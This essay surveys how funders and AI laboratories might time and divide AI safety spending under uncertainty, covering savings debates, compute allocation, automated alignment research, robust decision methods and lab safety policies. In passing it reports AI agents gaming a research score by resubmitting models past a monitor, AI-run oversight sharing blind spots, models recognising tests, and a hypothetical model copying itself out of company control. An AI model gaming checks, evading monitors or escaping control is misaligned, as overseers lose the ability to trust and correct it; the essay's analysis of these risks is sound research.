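In Fisher's model, the land stays as it is until the owner decides, whereas AI development continues whatever a safety funder does. Companies release systems, customers come to rely on them, and governments write rules around them, all of which make some later choices harder. Option value can therefore favor early action, and spending now may be the cautious course if doing nothing is the irreversible choice.

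Warnings can also come too late. Anyone relying on researchers' median forecast for famous mathematical problems would have been 28 years late. Even a clear warning is of little use if the danger arrives in two years and the response takes five. The longer a response takes, the less time a funder can safely wait, so a funder should estimate the response time before choosing to wait.

Early dangers also deserve extra weight because work done now can do more good if they arrive soon. In the 2017 slides *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, Cotton-Barratt compares two kinds of work by multiplying the ratio of their chances of being relevant by the ratio of the good they would do if relevant. Suppose that advanced AI is a quarter as likely to arrive in 5 years as in 50, but that a dollar spent now does ten times as much good in the 5-year case, because nobody else will have time to do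 the work. A dollar spent preparing for the early arrival is then worth 2.5 times as much as one spent preparing for the later arrival.

Organizations also need time to grow, which is one reason *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gives for a large increase in spending. The foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

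The foundation gives two main reasons. Many experts now think transformative AI, which would change society profoundly, could arrive within a few years. The foundation also expects a wave of new donors and wants them to find organizations that can use their money well. Because hiring and planning take time, it argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million over three years.

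Coefficient Giving thinks most of this work would be worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off. It has made a similar argument about its global health program. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) says that more donors are coming and that grantees need time to expand. He also says that Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Coefficient Giving helps to spend, has long preferred to spend faster. The new arguments about AI therefore support a policy that Good Ventures' founders already liked, which is a reason to look at the arguments closely, though it doesn't make them wrong.

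A shortage of people, however, is one reason to wait. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a second billion dollars this year would probably do less good than the first, and a donor who can't find a capable team loses little by holding on to the money for a while. Training new people is a better use of the money than bidding for those already in the field.

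The philosopher William MacAskill goes much further in favor of saving. In Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and the researcher Tom Davidson discuss the case for large donors to spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then. AI workers could also replace scarce human staff, so charities could expand without struggling to hire. In the invented example, a tenfold return would outweigh almost any loss from delay if a dollar still bought as much safety.

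Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* disputes that condition. MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which makes grants itself, recommends 30% to 50%. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money would grow along with everyone else's. In Manifund's example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If that donor's money and other future donors' wealth both grew tenfold, the donor's $10 billion would be 1% of the $1 trillion the field spent each year.

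Manifund's example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the funding. Taken literally, this means that a field spending $1 trillion achieves no more than one spending $2 billion, which is too pessimistic. But MacAskill's case for waiting assumes that money spent later will keep most of its value even when much more of it is available, which seems optimistic for work that depends on trust, access to governments or experience. MacAskill himself worries that good philanthropy may require learning from the real world step by step, which no amount of AI labor could speed up. He and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

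The two sides disagree less about what to do first. MacAskill thinks spending now to give more effectively later will often look best, and Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do much of this by starting organizations and showing donors what works. A funder can accept that argument without taking a view on how much AI shares will rise.

### Why laboratories have less time to wait

An AI company that waits may lose its lead. Alexander describes a plan in case governments fail to agree on a pause. Companies that take safety seriously would stop building more capable systems until the nearest company that doesn't had caught up. They would use that time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

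Alexander would have the companies pause at the last possible moment, because the AI systems helping with the research would then be most capable. By waiting, a company keeps the option of using its lead when it can learn the most from each month. But it doesn't know how long the lead is. If it expects six months and a rival releases a similar system after two, it loses the four months in which it had planned to finish the work. Pausing earlier would leave more room for error, but the AI helping with the research would be less capable.

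A laboratory can also increase safety research without pausing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking computing power from capability research delays new systems, which is a disadvantage if a rival is close behind, but taking it from customers causes no delay. In Gan's main calculation, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well would lower the resulting probabilities by less than one percentage point.

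Gan also finds that a laboratory loses little by committing computing power before it knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also makes AI more capable. The percentages depend on assumed relationships between computing power, safety knowledge and risk that nobody has been able to measure, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size. The model also includes a regulator that limits how much service customers can lose. A laboratory acting alone would have to consider whether slower service would drive customers to a competitor, reducing the revenue that pays for the research.

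### Leaving the research to later AI

Alexander's plan and MacAskill's savings both rely on future AI systems to do much of the work. If those systems can do in a day what takes a human team a year, it looks wasteful to pay the human team now. Ord had already listed better tools among the reasons to delay.

The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them and compared the scores. Each trial took about half an hour of training on one chip, and a run could last 48 hours.

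Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one failure, and together they covered seven. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

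Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Another of their experiments is closer to what a laboratory would need. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

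So it is already reasonable to leave some safety research to AI. But the agents depended on earlier work by people, who had identified the ten failures and built the tests that measured them. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique, and when Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This was a single run, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If safety researchers had spent the previous five years waiting for better AI, the agents would have had less research to build on and fewer tests to use.

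Agents of this type also can't improve a score that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues list new and rare failures as a central problem for the approach. Before 2025 nobody had a test for emergent misalignment, so agents set to reduce known failures would have had no reason to look for it. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. This might catch variations on old problems, but failures unlike any earlier ones would be the hardest to predict.

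Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, raise a deeper objection. They imagine that each generation of AI produces the evidence that the next is safe, and that people delegate more of the research each time. Some tasks in this chain, such as writing code for an experiment, are easy to check. Others require judgments that people tend to get wrong, such as whether good behavior in a test shows how a model will behave in the world. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers on these questions removes only the mistakes the reviewers notice.

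Combining the evidence is also difficult. A hundred studies that each find a model safe make a strong case if their errors are independent, but if copies of one AI did all the studies, they may share a blind spot, and each additional study then adds little. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here people might discover them only after a company has deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues stress that this could happen even if the AI doesn't deliberately sabotage the research.

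The August experiment avoided most of the hard judgments by using tests that people had chosen in advance. It still had a small version of the shared blind spot problem, because Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor that looked for cheating. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. The count would not include cheating that both the researcher and the monitor failed to recognize.

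These results suggest dividing the work by how easy it is to check. A funder can postpone much of the search for better fixes to failures that already have good tests, because AI will do it more cheaply later. Finding new failures, building tests for them and learning how to judge AI-written research are better done now, because future AI researchers will need all three from the start.

Time may be short even then. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so half-hour trials would miss them. If one experiment takes two weeks, a laboratory with a two-month lead can run only about four in sequence, however many AI researchers it has.

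## How can a plan be chosen without trusted probabilities?

A funder or laboratory that can't wait has to choose a plan while people still dispute the odds. One approach is to start with the plans and ask under what circumstances each would fail. Around 2000, researchers at RAND developed this idea into a procedure called Robust Decision Making. A computer simulates how each plan would do in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and people look for a plan with small regret in most of them. Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done.

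### Carbon taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures

Robalino and Lempert (2000), for example, applied the procedure to climate policy in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asking whether governments should subsidize clean energy as well as tax carbon. Economic theory favors the tax alone unless there are certain market failures, and people disagreed about how important those failures were.

The procedure starts with a list of strategies. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, and both together. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, and the subsidy started at 40% of the technology's cost.

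The next step is to model how actions lead to consequences. The model here simulated energy users who chose among technologies with high, medium and low emissions, such as coal, gas and renewables. Users could learn about a new technology from others who had tried it, and its price might fall as more users adopted it. Users differed in how much they cared about cost and disliked risk.

The model had more than 40 parameters, and nobody knew the right values for many of them. Robalino and Lempert gave the uncertain ones plausible ranges, then used a search program to find combinations that fitted the known facts. Each combination had to reproduce the energy mix and emissions of 1995, and no technology could go from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years, a limit that still allowed faster change than has occurred historically. The search found 1,611 acceptable combinations. Their projected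 carbon emissions in the 21st century ranged from about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tons a year.

To measure regret, the researchers first simplified the problem so that people could interpret it. Using the 1,611 combinations, they identified the four parameters that most affected the market share of clean technology in 2045: how fast prices fell with use, how much users learned from one another, how much users differed, and how much they disliked risk. The researchers varied these four, along with the damage from climate change, and held the rest at their averages. For each setting, they compared a plan's total economic output from 1995 to 2045, in present value, with that of the best plan.

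The subsidy alone was never a good choice. The tax alone did best in a textbook economy, where users are alike, learn little from one another and see little fall in prices. When users differed more, learned more from one another and saw prices fall further, the combined plan usually did best.

Robalino and Lempert then worked backward to find what someone would have to believe to prefer the combined plan. They would have to see at least about a one-in-three chance that learning and falling prices were important. People who put that chance at 40% and 90% could therefore agree on the policy while still disagreeing about the economy.

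The last step is to look for counterexamples, because a conclusion based on five parameters might not hold when the others change. A search program examined about 5,000 points across the whole range for cases in which the tax alone did better. It found some with no learning, and some with little learning among users who were all alike, which fitted the earlier result. It also found that the tax did better when energy prices didn't affect economic growth, a relationship the researchers had previously held fixed. At some other points, chance affected the results so much that the researchers couldn't tell which plan was better. When a search like this finds serious failures, the planners revise the strategies and repeat the steps.

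The study has limits that apply to the method generally. Robalino and Lempert say that their picture of how users learn from one another is almost certainly a poor one. Their measure of regret stops in 2045, so it leaves out later climate damage. All 1,611 futures combine settings that the researchers had thought of, so a computer search can find a combination nobody expected but can't add a parameter that is missing from the model.

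### Plans that change along the way

The tax and subsidy had rules for when they would change. If the world economy shrank, the tax fell back to $100, because politicians would probably not keep raising it in a recession. The subsidy ended permanently once low-emission technology had more than half the market, or if the technology still had less than 20% after 15 years.

An adaptive plan like this specifies what to do now, what to monitor, and how to respond to particular results. Planners call the things they monitor "signposts" and the results that prompt an agreed action "triggers".

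Adaptive rules made a large difference for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures. The plan failed in about 120 of them, meaning that it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. High costs came from a combination of at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less rainwater reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected.

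RAND then tested a version with the same first steps, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take further action if the gap passed a set size. Failures fell to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some additional recycling and water storage at the start, which failed in 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from monitoring and adjusting. These results are simulated, though, and assume the agency will keep checking for 25 years and act when it should.

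### Regret in the invented example

In the invented example, project A suits scenario 1, project B suits scenario 2, and project C builds general capacity. The table shows the regret for each project in each future. In the last two rows, the funder can later move half the money to whichever project fits best.

| Plan | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Unlisted future | Largest regret | Expected value with the original guesses |
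|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Project B | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Project C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Start with A, can move half | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Start with C, can move half | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.8 |

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If the funder can't move money later, this rule favors project C, while expected value favors project A. The results differ because expected value takes into account the 60% chance of scenario 1, which favors project A, while minimax regret doesn't use probabilities.

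The funder can also work backward from the choice to the probabilities that would justify it, as Robalino and Lempert did. If scenario 2 and the unlisted future share the remaining probability equally, project A has a higher expected value than C only when scenario 1 is more than 44% likely. Below about 17%, project B is best. Advisers who put scenario 1 at 50% and 80% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose A, but advisers who say 30% and 60% should keep discussing it, because their disagreement changes the decision.

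In the climate study, a model produced every score, whereas project C's score of 4 in the unlisted future is only an assumption. Minimax regret would select C even if that score were 0, because C's largest regret comes from scenarios 1 and 2. The rule selects C as a compromise between those two listed scenarios, so the result is not evidence that general capacity protects against surprises.

The expected-value case for C depends on this assumption. If C scored only 1 in the unlisted future, as A and B do, it would be no better than splitting the money evenly between A and B, so no set of probabilities would give it a higher expected value than both.

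The last two rows show that being able to change course can matter more than the first choice. Starting with C and moving half the money later has a higher expected value than committing permanently to A, and its largest regret is a quarter as large. But the funder has to find out in time which future has arrived, and a future that isn't on the list may have no signpost.

### Does counting futures smuggle in probabilities?

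Supporters of Robust Decision Making usually recommend a plan that does acceptably well across as wide a range of futures as possible, rather than one that only keeps the worst case small. This rule is called robust satisficing, and to satisfice means to settle for an option that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, raise one challenge about the rule's use of probabilities and another about settling for good enough.

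Doing well in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures is impressive only if those futures deserve roughly equal weight. But weighting them equally looks a lot like giving each a probability of one in 1,000, and the method was supposed to avoid such numbers. The count also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. In the invented example, if "good enough" means a score of at least 6, projects A and B each pass in one future out of three. If the funder then splits scenario 1 into four variants, A passes in four futures out of six, although nothing about the world has changed.

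Weighing sets of probabilities instead of futures has a similar problem. In the 1960s Martin Starr proposed choosing the plan that is best under the largest share of all possible sets of probabilities, with each set weighted equally. RAND's researchers have named this rule as an inspiration. In the invented example, plan C is best under 37.5% of the sets, and A and B are each best under about 31%. But the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that anyone who puts weights on rival sets of probabilities can average them into one set. Here the average is one-third for each future, which is the kind of precise guess the method was meant to avoid.

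In defense of the method, Mogensen and Thorstad reply that Savage's objection assumes that one set of probabilities is correct and that we don't know which. When evidence is thin, perhaps no single set is correct. The philosopher James Joyce argues that someone with incomplete evidence should have correspondingly incomplete opinions, which a range of probabilities describes better than any one number. We can then ask how much of that range favors a plan without estimating the chance that each set of probabilities in it is correct, just as a committee can vote without anyone estimating the chance that each member is right.

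They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is. Supporters of Robust Decision Making often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also doesn't help when an analyst counts futures, which is more common, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

Minimax regret doesn't involve counting scenarios, so splitting scenario 1 into variants with the same scores doesn't change the result. Its weakness is that a single extreme future can determine the choice, so someone who dislikes a plan could get it rejected by thinking of one future in which it does terribly.

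It is safer to use the method to find what someone would have to believe to prefer each plan, and leave the probabilities to the decision maker. A planner can also use probabilities where people trust them and regret where they don't. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model, then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret across models with different structures, because experts have no strong consensus on how likely each structure is to be right.

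### Why settle for "good enough"?

The economist Herbert Simon recommended satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough, to people who come across options one at a time, because looking for a better one takes effort. That reason doesn't apply to a funder who already has three proposals to choose from. The philosopher Michael Slote thought that settling for less could be rational even when a better option is already available. In his example, a dying man in a fairy tale is given one wish and asks for his family to be comfortably well-off, though he could have asked for more.

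Accepting any plan that is good enough is a poor model for public policy, because a government could reject a climate plan that costs less and cuts emissions further in every future than the one it chooses. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that robust satisficing can be a minimum requirement, with a separate rule to remove any plan that is worse than another in every future.

They find a better defense in voting theory, where each possible set of probabilities acts as a voter. Starr's rule resembles an election in which voters name only their favorite, so similar candidates split the vote. If the funder divides project C into two nearly identical proposals, each comes first under about 19% of the sets of probabilities, and A and B now tie for first with 31% each. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If a project needs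 an expected benefit of at least 4 to be acceptable, both versions of C are acceptable under every set of probabilities, while A and B are acceptable under 40%. Avoiding vote splitting is an advantage because researchers can divide a program into as many proposals as they like.

However, the defense requires a fixed standard, and studies of this kind usually use regret, which depends on the other plans available. If someone proposes a project D that scores 16 in scenario 1, 0 in scenario 2 and −8 in the unlisted future, where it does harm, the largest regret becomes 10 for A, 11 for C, 12 for D and 16 for B. Adding D switches the minimax regret choice from C to A, even though the funder won't choose D.

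RAND researchers have defended regret as a measure by arguing that decision makers don't want to look foolish later for ignoring a better alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. If climate change made the planet uninhabitable and no available policy could have prevented it, regret would be zero because no alternative would have done better, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

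Someone still has to choose the fixed standard, and that choice can reverse the result. If the required expected benefit is 4, project C passes under every set of probabilities. If it is slightly above 5, C never passes, while A and B each pass under about 28% of the sets. The right standard for AI safety depends on what partial success is worth. If each piece of work lowers the risk a little, a project that scores about 5 in every future is attractive. But if a safeguard is useless until it is nearly complete, a plan that does half the job in every future may not prevent a catastrophe in any of them, and the funder should take a chance on A or B.

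Mogensen and Thorstad also acknowledge that many voting methods have no threshold for acceptable options. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favorite without being the best method overall, so their case for choosing a "good enough" option is incomplete.

### Does the method improve decisions?

There is little direct evidence of how well the method works. Mogensen and Thorstad consider it too young to have a suitable track record, since the policies it informs take decades to play out. Past failures of prediction support every method that avoids predictions equally, so they give no reason to choose this one over the others.

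Presenting scenarios instead of forecasts seems to change what people choose. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a way of managing a fishery under considerable uncertainty. Some used a tool that presented scenarios, and others one that presented forecasts. The scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. The experiment measured only choices, so it can't show whether the scenario group would have done better with a real fishery. If the worst futures were very unlikely, extra attention to them could have made the decisions worse.

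The method may also have influenced a law. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and Congress agreed to pay part of the losses from very large attacks. In 2007 it had to decide whether to continue the program. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the program would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would give uninsured owners nothing after an attack. RAND varied this assumption and 16 others over thousands of simulations. It found that the program saved taxpayers money under a wide range of assumptions, including almost any level of compensation above zero.

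Congress renewed the program, and Lempert and colleagues say that the analysis contributed significantly to the debate. But this is RAND's account of its own work, and Congress might have renewed the program anyway. The analysis was more clearly useful in exposing a doubtful assumption on which the official estimates depended. A careful critic could have found that assumption without thousands of simulations, but the simulations showed that it mattered more than most other assumptions.

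Use of these methods is still limited. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, by Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, attributes this partly to scattered resources and notes that the available guidance is biased toward water-related subjects. According to *Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems* (2025), nobody had systematically assessed whether the methods suit problems in which several uncertain conditions interact. AI policy is a problem of that type.

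### AI policy has proposals but few calculations

Recent papers on AI policy recommend robust planning more often than they carry it out. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies agree in advance on triggers that would automatically start stricter access controls, an independent review or a suspension. A trigger could be an AI system gaining a certain capability or incidents following a certain pattern. The arrangements should work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, and officials would review them every three or six months. Xavier says the paper does not test the proposal.

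*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends Robust Decision Making but doesn't run any simulations. It also proposes a public registry of how companies and governments would respond to particular scenarios. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) consulted 29 European experts in two rounds about tensions in the EU's approach to AI, including whether its rules would keep up with the technology. The results are expert opinions, which could help someone choose what to put in a model.

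Robalino and Lempert compared the regret of carbon policies across thousands of simulated futures. A similar published study of AI policies is hard to find, likely in part because of a lack of data. Robalino and Lempert could discard any combination of assumptions that failed to reproduce the energy market of 1995. There is no similar record of how spending on AI safety changes the chance of a catastrophe, so modelers could rule out almost no assumptions about that effect.

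Simulations could still be useful if people don't treat their output as a forecast. Gan's model of how a laboratory divides its computing power would be a reasonable starting point. Someone could run it thousands of times with different assumptions about safety research, competition and risk, then look for the conditions under which moving computing power from customers to safety research stops being worthwhile. The laboratory would learn which assumptions it most needed to check, but not how likely a catastrophe was.

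### Laboratory safety policies as sets of triggers

Some AI companies already have partly adaptive plans. Their safety policies set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. In the versions Mengesha describes, which the companies may since have revised, Anthropic divided models into AI Safety Levels, OpenAI had High and Critical risk categories, and Google DeepMind used Critical Capability Levels. The policies named who would make decisions and what documents they needed. They also committed the companies to stop work on a model or withhold it if it lacked the required safeguards.

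Test results are the signposts in these plans, and capability levels are the triggers. The main advantage is that a company doesn't have to predict when a capability will arrive, which forecasters have done badly. Tests also measure a model's capabilities more directly than legal thresholds based on the computing power used to train it.

The policies are weaker against developments of an unexpected form or kind. Mengesha says they treat each category of danger separately and have no explicit triggers for some cases that cross between categories. For example, a cyberattack might disrupt safety procedures in a biology laboratory, or a model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, leaving people unsure how dangerous it was.

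The water agency's trigger was broader because the agency would respond whenever supply fell short of demand, whether the cause was drought, a growing population or something nobody had listed. A laboratory could similarly agree to investigate, and to delay a release, whenever a model did something seriously harmful that its tests had not predicted. Emergent misalignment might well have set off such a trigger, even though it is not a dangerous capability in the usual sense.

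However, a broad trigger is easier to dispute. Staff under pressure to release a model could say that the behavior wasn't serious or that the tests had more or less predicted it. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and lead to pressure for weaker standards, while missed alarms let harm build up. A company could reduce the problem by keeping the first response small, such as a two-day investigation by people outside the product team.

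Mengesha considers the policies strongest at controlling a company's own decision to deploy a model, but controlling deployment does little about harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A trigger for that danger would have to come before the test, and the company might then isolate the test more thoroughly or not run it.

A policy can also adapt in the wrong direction. According to Mengesha, Anthropic has said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. One argument for this is that a careful company that falls far behind may lose its influence over how the technology develops. But protection could then weaken just as the world became more dangerous.

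Robalino and Lempert had a similar problem with their carbon tax. They expected governments to abandon the higher rates in a recession, so they wrote that into the plan before testing it. A laboratory could do the same by assuming that a less careful competitor is six months ahead, then working out which of its own safeguards it would keep and how much protection they would give.

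## How should money and people be spread across approaches?

A funder with $100 million can divide it among several projects. There are three main reasons to do so, and they don't always favor the same portfolio.

One reason to spread money across approaches is diminishing returns. The first $10 million for a research area pays for its best people and ideas, and the tenth $10 million pays for weaker ones, so at some point the next dollar does more good elsewhere. This is true even for a funder who doesn't mind risk.

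A funder can also pay for several approaches to the same problem and drop most of them after early results. This helps only if someone can tell good approaches from bad ones before the work becomes expensive.

The last reason to spread funding is risk aversion, which leads a funder to accept a lower average result in exchange for a smaller chance of achieving nothing. Households do this with their savings because losing $10,000 can hurt more than gaining $10,000 helps. The argument is weaker for a foundation that wants to make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by two percentage points, and another is certain to cut it by one. Both cut the risk by one point on average. Staff may still prefer the second project because having nothing to show for a grant is embarrassing, but choosing it would not make the public any safer on average.

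*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, which studies when managers should run several approaches at once, similarly distinguishes getting better information for a decision from hedging against a bad outcome.

### Dividing the $100 million

In the invented example, project A is aimed at scenario 1, project B is aimed at scenario 2, and project C builds general capacity.

With constant returns, half the money buys half the benefit. A funder who dislikes risk might then put half into A and half into B, which yields 5 in either scenario and 1 in an unlisted future. The split removes the chance of scoring 0 but lowers the expected value from 6.2 to 4.2. Project C alone scores 5, 5 and 4, which matches or beats the split in every future, so the funder should choose C.

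Now suppose that returns diminish, and a project's benefit grows with the square root of its share of the money, so that a quarter of the money buys half the benefit. In the best split, the last dollar in each project adds the same expected benefit, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar. Under the square-root rule, each project's share is therefore proportional to the square of its expected value. The squares of 6.2, 2.2 and 4.8 are about 38, 5 and 23, so about 58% goes to A, 7% to B and 35% to C.

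| Plan | Returns | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Unlisted future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | Constant | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.2 |
| All C | Either | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |
| All A | Either | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Half A, half B | Diminishing | 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 58% A, 7% B, 35% C | Diminishing | 10.6 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 8.1 |

The best split has a higher expected value than any single project, so even a risk-neutral funder would prefer it. But the square-root rule is an assumption. It makes the first dollars given to any project extremely productive, so the best split always includes some money for every project, including project B.

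The results are less encouraging in the unlisted column, where Project C supplies 2.4 of the best split's 3.4 points. If the funder listed ten more scenarios and funded a specialized project for each, all 12 specialized projects together would still score only 1 in an unlisted future with constant returns. Under the square-root rule they could reach about 3.5, but only if each project, though aimed at the wrong future, happened to help in a different way. Spreading money over listed scenarios protects a funder against picking the wrong one, but it gives little protection against an unlisted future unless some of the work is useful outside the scenario it was meant for.

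### Paying for several attempts at once

In 1961 Richard Nelson, an economist who studied military research for RAND, argued that paying for competing projects can be cheaper than paying for one. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) explains his example, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft but doesn't know which design is best. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests have a 40% chance of showing that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months.

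With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance of having no good design falls from 60% to 36%, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million. The second prototype lowers the expected cost by $2 million, and the aircraft is also ready sooner.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the obvious alternative of building one prototype and trying another only if the first disappoints. The last row of the table shows this plan with a limit of three prototypes. The final column adds Nelson's assumed delay cost of $1 million per month.

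| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Trying designs one after another is the cheapest of these plans if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. Parallel work is better above that figure, so the choice depends heavily on urgency. A funder who expects dangerous AI within three years should run more attempts at once than one who expects it in 20.

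A funder can also combine the two by running batches of projects in sequence. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. Under the cheapest schedule, the funder starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following periods, and stops as soon as one succeeds. The largest batches come last because an early success may make them unnecessary. The funder has more reason to wait between batches if the results of one project improve the next, but more reason to run projects in parallel if several successes are worth more than one, as with safeguards that back each other up.

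The US atomic bomb program shows how unreliable early rankings can be. The government at first backed five ways of producing the nuclear material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. According to Scherer, the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Spinning uranium in centrifuges was among the favorites in December 1941, but the government canceled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. A funder who had put everything into the favorite could have lost years during the war.

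*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that parallel work makes the most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Some AI safety research fits these conditions well, such as the short, cheap trials of training methods in Anthropic's experiment with AI researchers.

Funding several small attempts and expanding the ones that succeed is less suitable when the question is whether a method will work on systems that don't exist yet. Engineers can learn a lot about a finished aircraft from a test flight, but a method that makes a 2026 model honest may fail on a 2029 model that can recognize the test. The funder could pay for ten attempts, see all ten pass, and have no better idea which to expand.

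### Different projects can fail together

Ten projects are much safer than one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques, each of which has a 10% chance of failing and is enough to prevent harm if it works. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

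A small overlap in why techniques fail is enough to remove most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose each technique has a 10% chance of failing, and half of that comes from a shared assumption that might be wrong. Two techniques then fail together about 5.3% of the time, instead of 1%. Adding eight more only reduces this to 5%, because none of them helps when the shared assumption is wrong.

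Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three are cheap to add to current training. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could defeat all three, even though they look like separate safeguards. Those conditions are AI that becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps, a model that learns to deceive early in training, emergent misalignment, tasks where checking an answer is as hard as producing it, and good behavior that doesn't carry over to new situations.

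A more varied pair might be debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Only the last of the five conditions threatens both. These are exploratory judgments about a sample of techniques, and nobody has shown that debate works in the most capable models. But the judgments suggest that a technique that fails more often can be the better addition to a portfolio if it fails at different times from the others.

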